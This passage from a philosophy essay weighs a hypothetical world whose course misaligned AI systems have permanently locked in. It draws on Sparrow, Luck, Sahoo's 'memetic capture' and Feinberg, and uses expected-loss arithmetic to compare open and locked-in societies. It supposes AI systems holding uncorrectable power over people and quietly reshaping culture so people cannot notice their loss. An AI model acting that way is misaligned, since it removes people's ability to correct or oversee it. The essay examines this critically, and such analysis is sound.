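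Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to AI. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky is supposed to have said that if we are lucky, intelligent machines might keep us as pets. Sparrow thinks we should not want this even from machines that wish us well, because even kind owners have power over their pets. A baker in the locked-in world may run her shop as she pleases, but if the systems could close it tomorrow and nobody could stop them, they dominate her. A democratic government could also close her shop, but she and the other voters have some control over what it does.

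Luck (2025), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that being dominated by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad. For comparison, a religious person may believe that God has unlimited power over her without feeling degraded. But she usually also believes that God is perfectly good, whereas the systems in the test case are misaligned, so it is hard to see why anyone should trust them to stay kind.

A more difficult objection is that only an agent can dominate people. An avalanche that destroys the baker's shop doesn't dominate her. If the systems have no will and only carry out a fixed process, the people in the locked-in world may be victims of an accident, like the fisherman. Still, the systems choose laws and respond to what people do, which makes them much more like a government than an avalanche. Berlin's point holds either way, because an option closed by accident is still closed. On his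 own view, though, only obstacles that people are responsible for restrict political freedom, so we would have to trace the closure back to the systems' developers to count it as a restriction.

### A mistake that nobody can correct

The comparisons so far are based on the assumption that life in the locked-in world is good and stays good. But people could be wrong about that, and if they were, they could not change course.

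Suppose a society lasts 100 generations and has a 20% chance of having a bad arrangement. If an open society corrects a bad arrangement after 5 generations, it can expect 0.2 × 5 = 1 bad generation on average. A locked-in society never corrects it, so the average is 0.2 × 100 = 20.

These figures are an illustration and depend on several assumptions:

- Both societies have the same chance of starting with a bad arrangement.
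- The open society always notices a bad arrangement, takes exactly 5 generations to replace it, and replaces it with a good one.
- Good arrangements stay good, and bad ones do not improve by themselves.
- Every generation has the same number of people and counts equally, and every bad generation is equally bad.

Changing some of these assumptions makes little difference to the ranking. For example, if each generation counts 3% less than the one before, the expected loss is about 0.9 bad generations in the open society and 6.3 in the locked-in one. The lock-in could be better if whoever chose the arrangement was much less likely to make a mistake. If the risk of a mistake is 20% in the open society, it would have to be below 1% in the locked-in one.

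The assumption that an open society notices its mistakes is much more questionable. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that AI could change a culture so that people no longer feel the loss that would prompt them to correct it. People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering. But culture shapes what they want and value, so when AI systems gradually change it, people may feel only that their tastes have changed. Sahoo uses "memetic capture" for a process in which AI agents replace people in producing, selecting, passing on and contesting ideas, until culture no longer mainly serves human flourishing and people can't recognise what has happened.

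This could happen in three ways. AI systems may produce stories, music and analysis more cheaply than people can. They may determine which ideas reach whom. They may also replace the friends, teachers and opponents with whom people work out what they believe. Sahoo considers the last change the most profound. Someone who discusses politics only with an AI companion may never hear another person say that things used to be different.

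If Sahoo is right, having the power to change course is not enough. In the calculation, people who never noticed that their arrangement was bad would never replace it, so the open society would also have 20 expected bad generations, even if it held free elections throughout. A lock-in would also prevent people who did notice from acting.

*Memetic Capture*, a workshop paper, gives a conceptual argument and does not show that cultures have lost the ability to notice their mistakes in this way. Some kinds of decline, such as worse health or shorter lives, would be hard to miss. Dissenters, old books and foreign visitors can also remind people of other ways to live. An absence of complaint does not prove that AI has captured people's values, because they may simply like how they live. Elster's warning against inferring manipulation too quickly applies here too.

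Sahoo partly avoids this risk by proposing measures that don't depend on how people feel. One is the share of social time that people spend with other people instead of AI. Someone who talks to friends for three hours and to an AI for one scores 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. A falling score would be a reason to investigate, though it could not show that anyone was worse off. Sahoo also admits that a community might freely choose a way of life that lowers its scores, and proposes respecting that choice while preserving the means of reversing it later. This is a sensible compromise for people who disagree about whether their culture has changed for the better, but it isn't possible in the locked-in world.

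### Good arrangements and welcome closures

An open society can also abandon a good arrangement. Suppose good arrangements last 20 generations on average before they go bad, and people again take 5 generations to put things right. In the long run, 5 of every 25 generations, or 20%, are bad, the same share as in the locked-in society. The share is about 9% if good arrangements last 50 generations and about 33% if they last only 10. Twenty generations is roughly five hundred years, and few political systems have lasted that long, so the objection is serious.

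This argument better supports locking in an arrangement that we have strong reason to think is good than accepting whatever a misaligned system happens to fix. Nobody chose the locked-in world's course because it was good for people, so the 20% estimate of the chance that it is bad may be far too low. Even if the estimate is right, it is the chance that all 100 generations will be bad, whereas an open society is likely to go through several bad periods and recover from them. Someone who wants above all to avoid the worst outcome would prefer the open society even if the two societies' average outcomes were equal.

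A permanent change is not bad merely because it is permanent. If humanity could end slavery so thoroughly that nobody could ever bring it back, hardly anyone would miss the option. The irreversibility calculation gives the same result, because the expected loss depends on the chance of a mistake, and the chance that we are wrong to reject slavery is close to zero. Ending slavery also gives the people freed far more options than it takes from those who held power over them.

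The locked-in world fixes many questions at once. If we were 99% sure of the right answer to each of 100 separate questions, the chance that we were right about all of them would be only about 37%. So it would be safer to close a few options about which we are nearly certain than to fix a society's whole direction. History supports this caution, since many past societies accepted slavery as natural. If one of them had been able to fix its laws for good, it might have made slavery permanent and sincerely welcomed the result.

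Finally, every upbringing closes options. A girl who grows up speaking Portuguese on a farm will not become a native speaker of Korean or a champion figure skater, but nobody has harmed her. Parents cannot raise a child without shaping what she wants. Clara's wants may have formed under a narrower set of options than her grandmother's, but the same is true in some respect of almost everyone.

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off important options before a child is old enough to choose for herself. He was writing partly about Amish parents who wanted to take their children out of school at about fourteen. No parent can keep every option open, so the right has to cover the most important ones and allow for reasonable disagreement about which those are. But even an Amish child who leaves school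 early can, though with difficulty, leave the community as an adult and find people who live differently. Clara has no self-governing society to move to, and she cannot give her own children that choice either.
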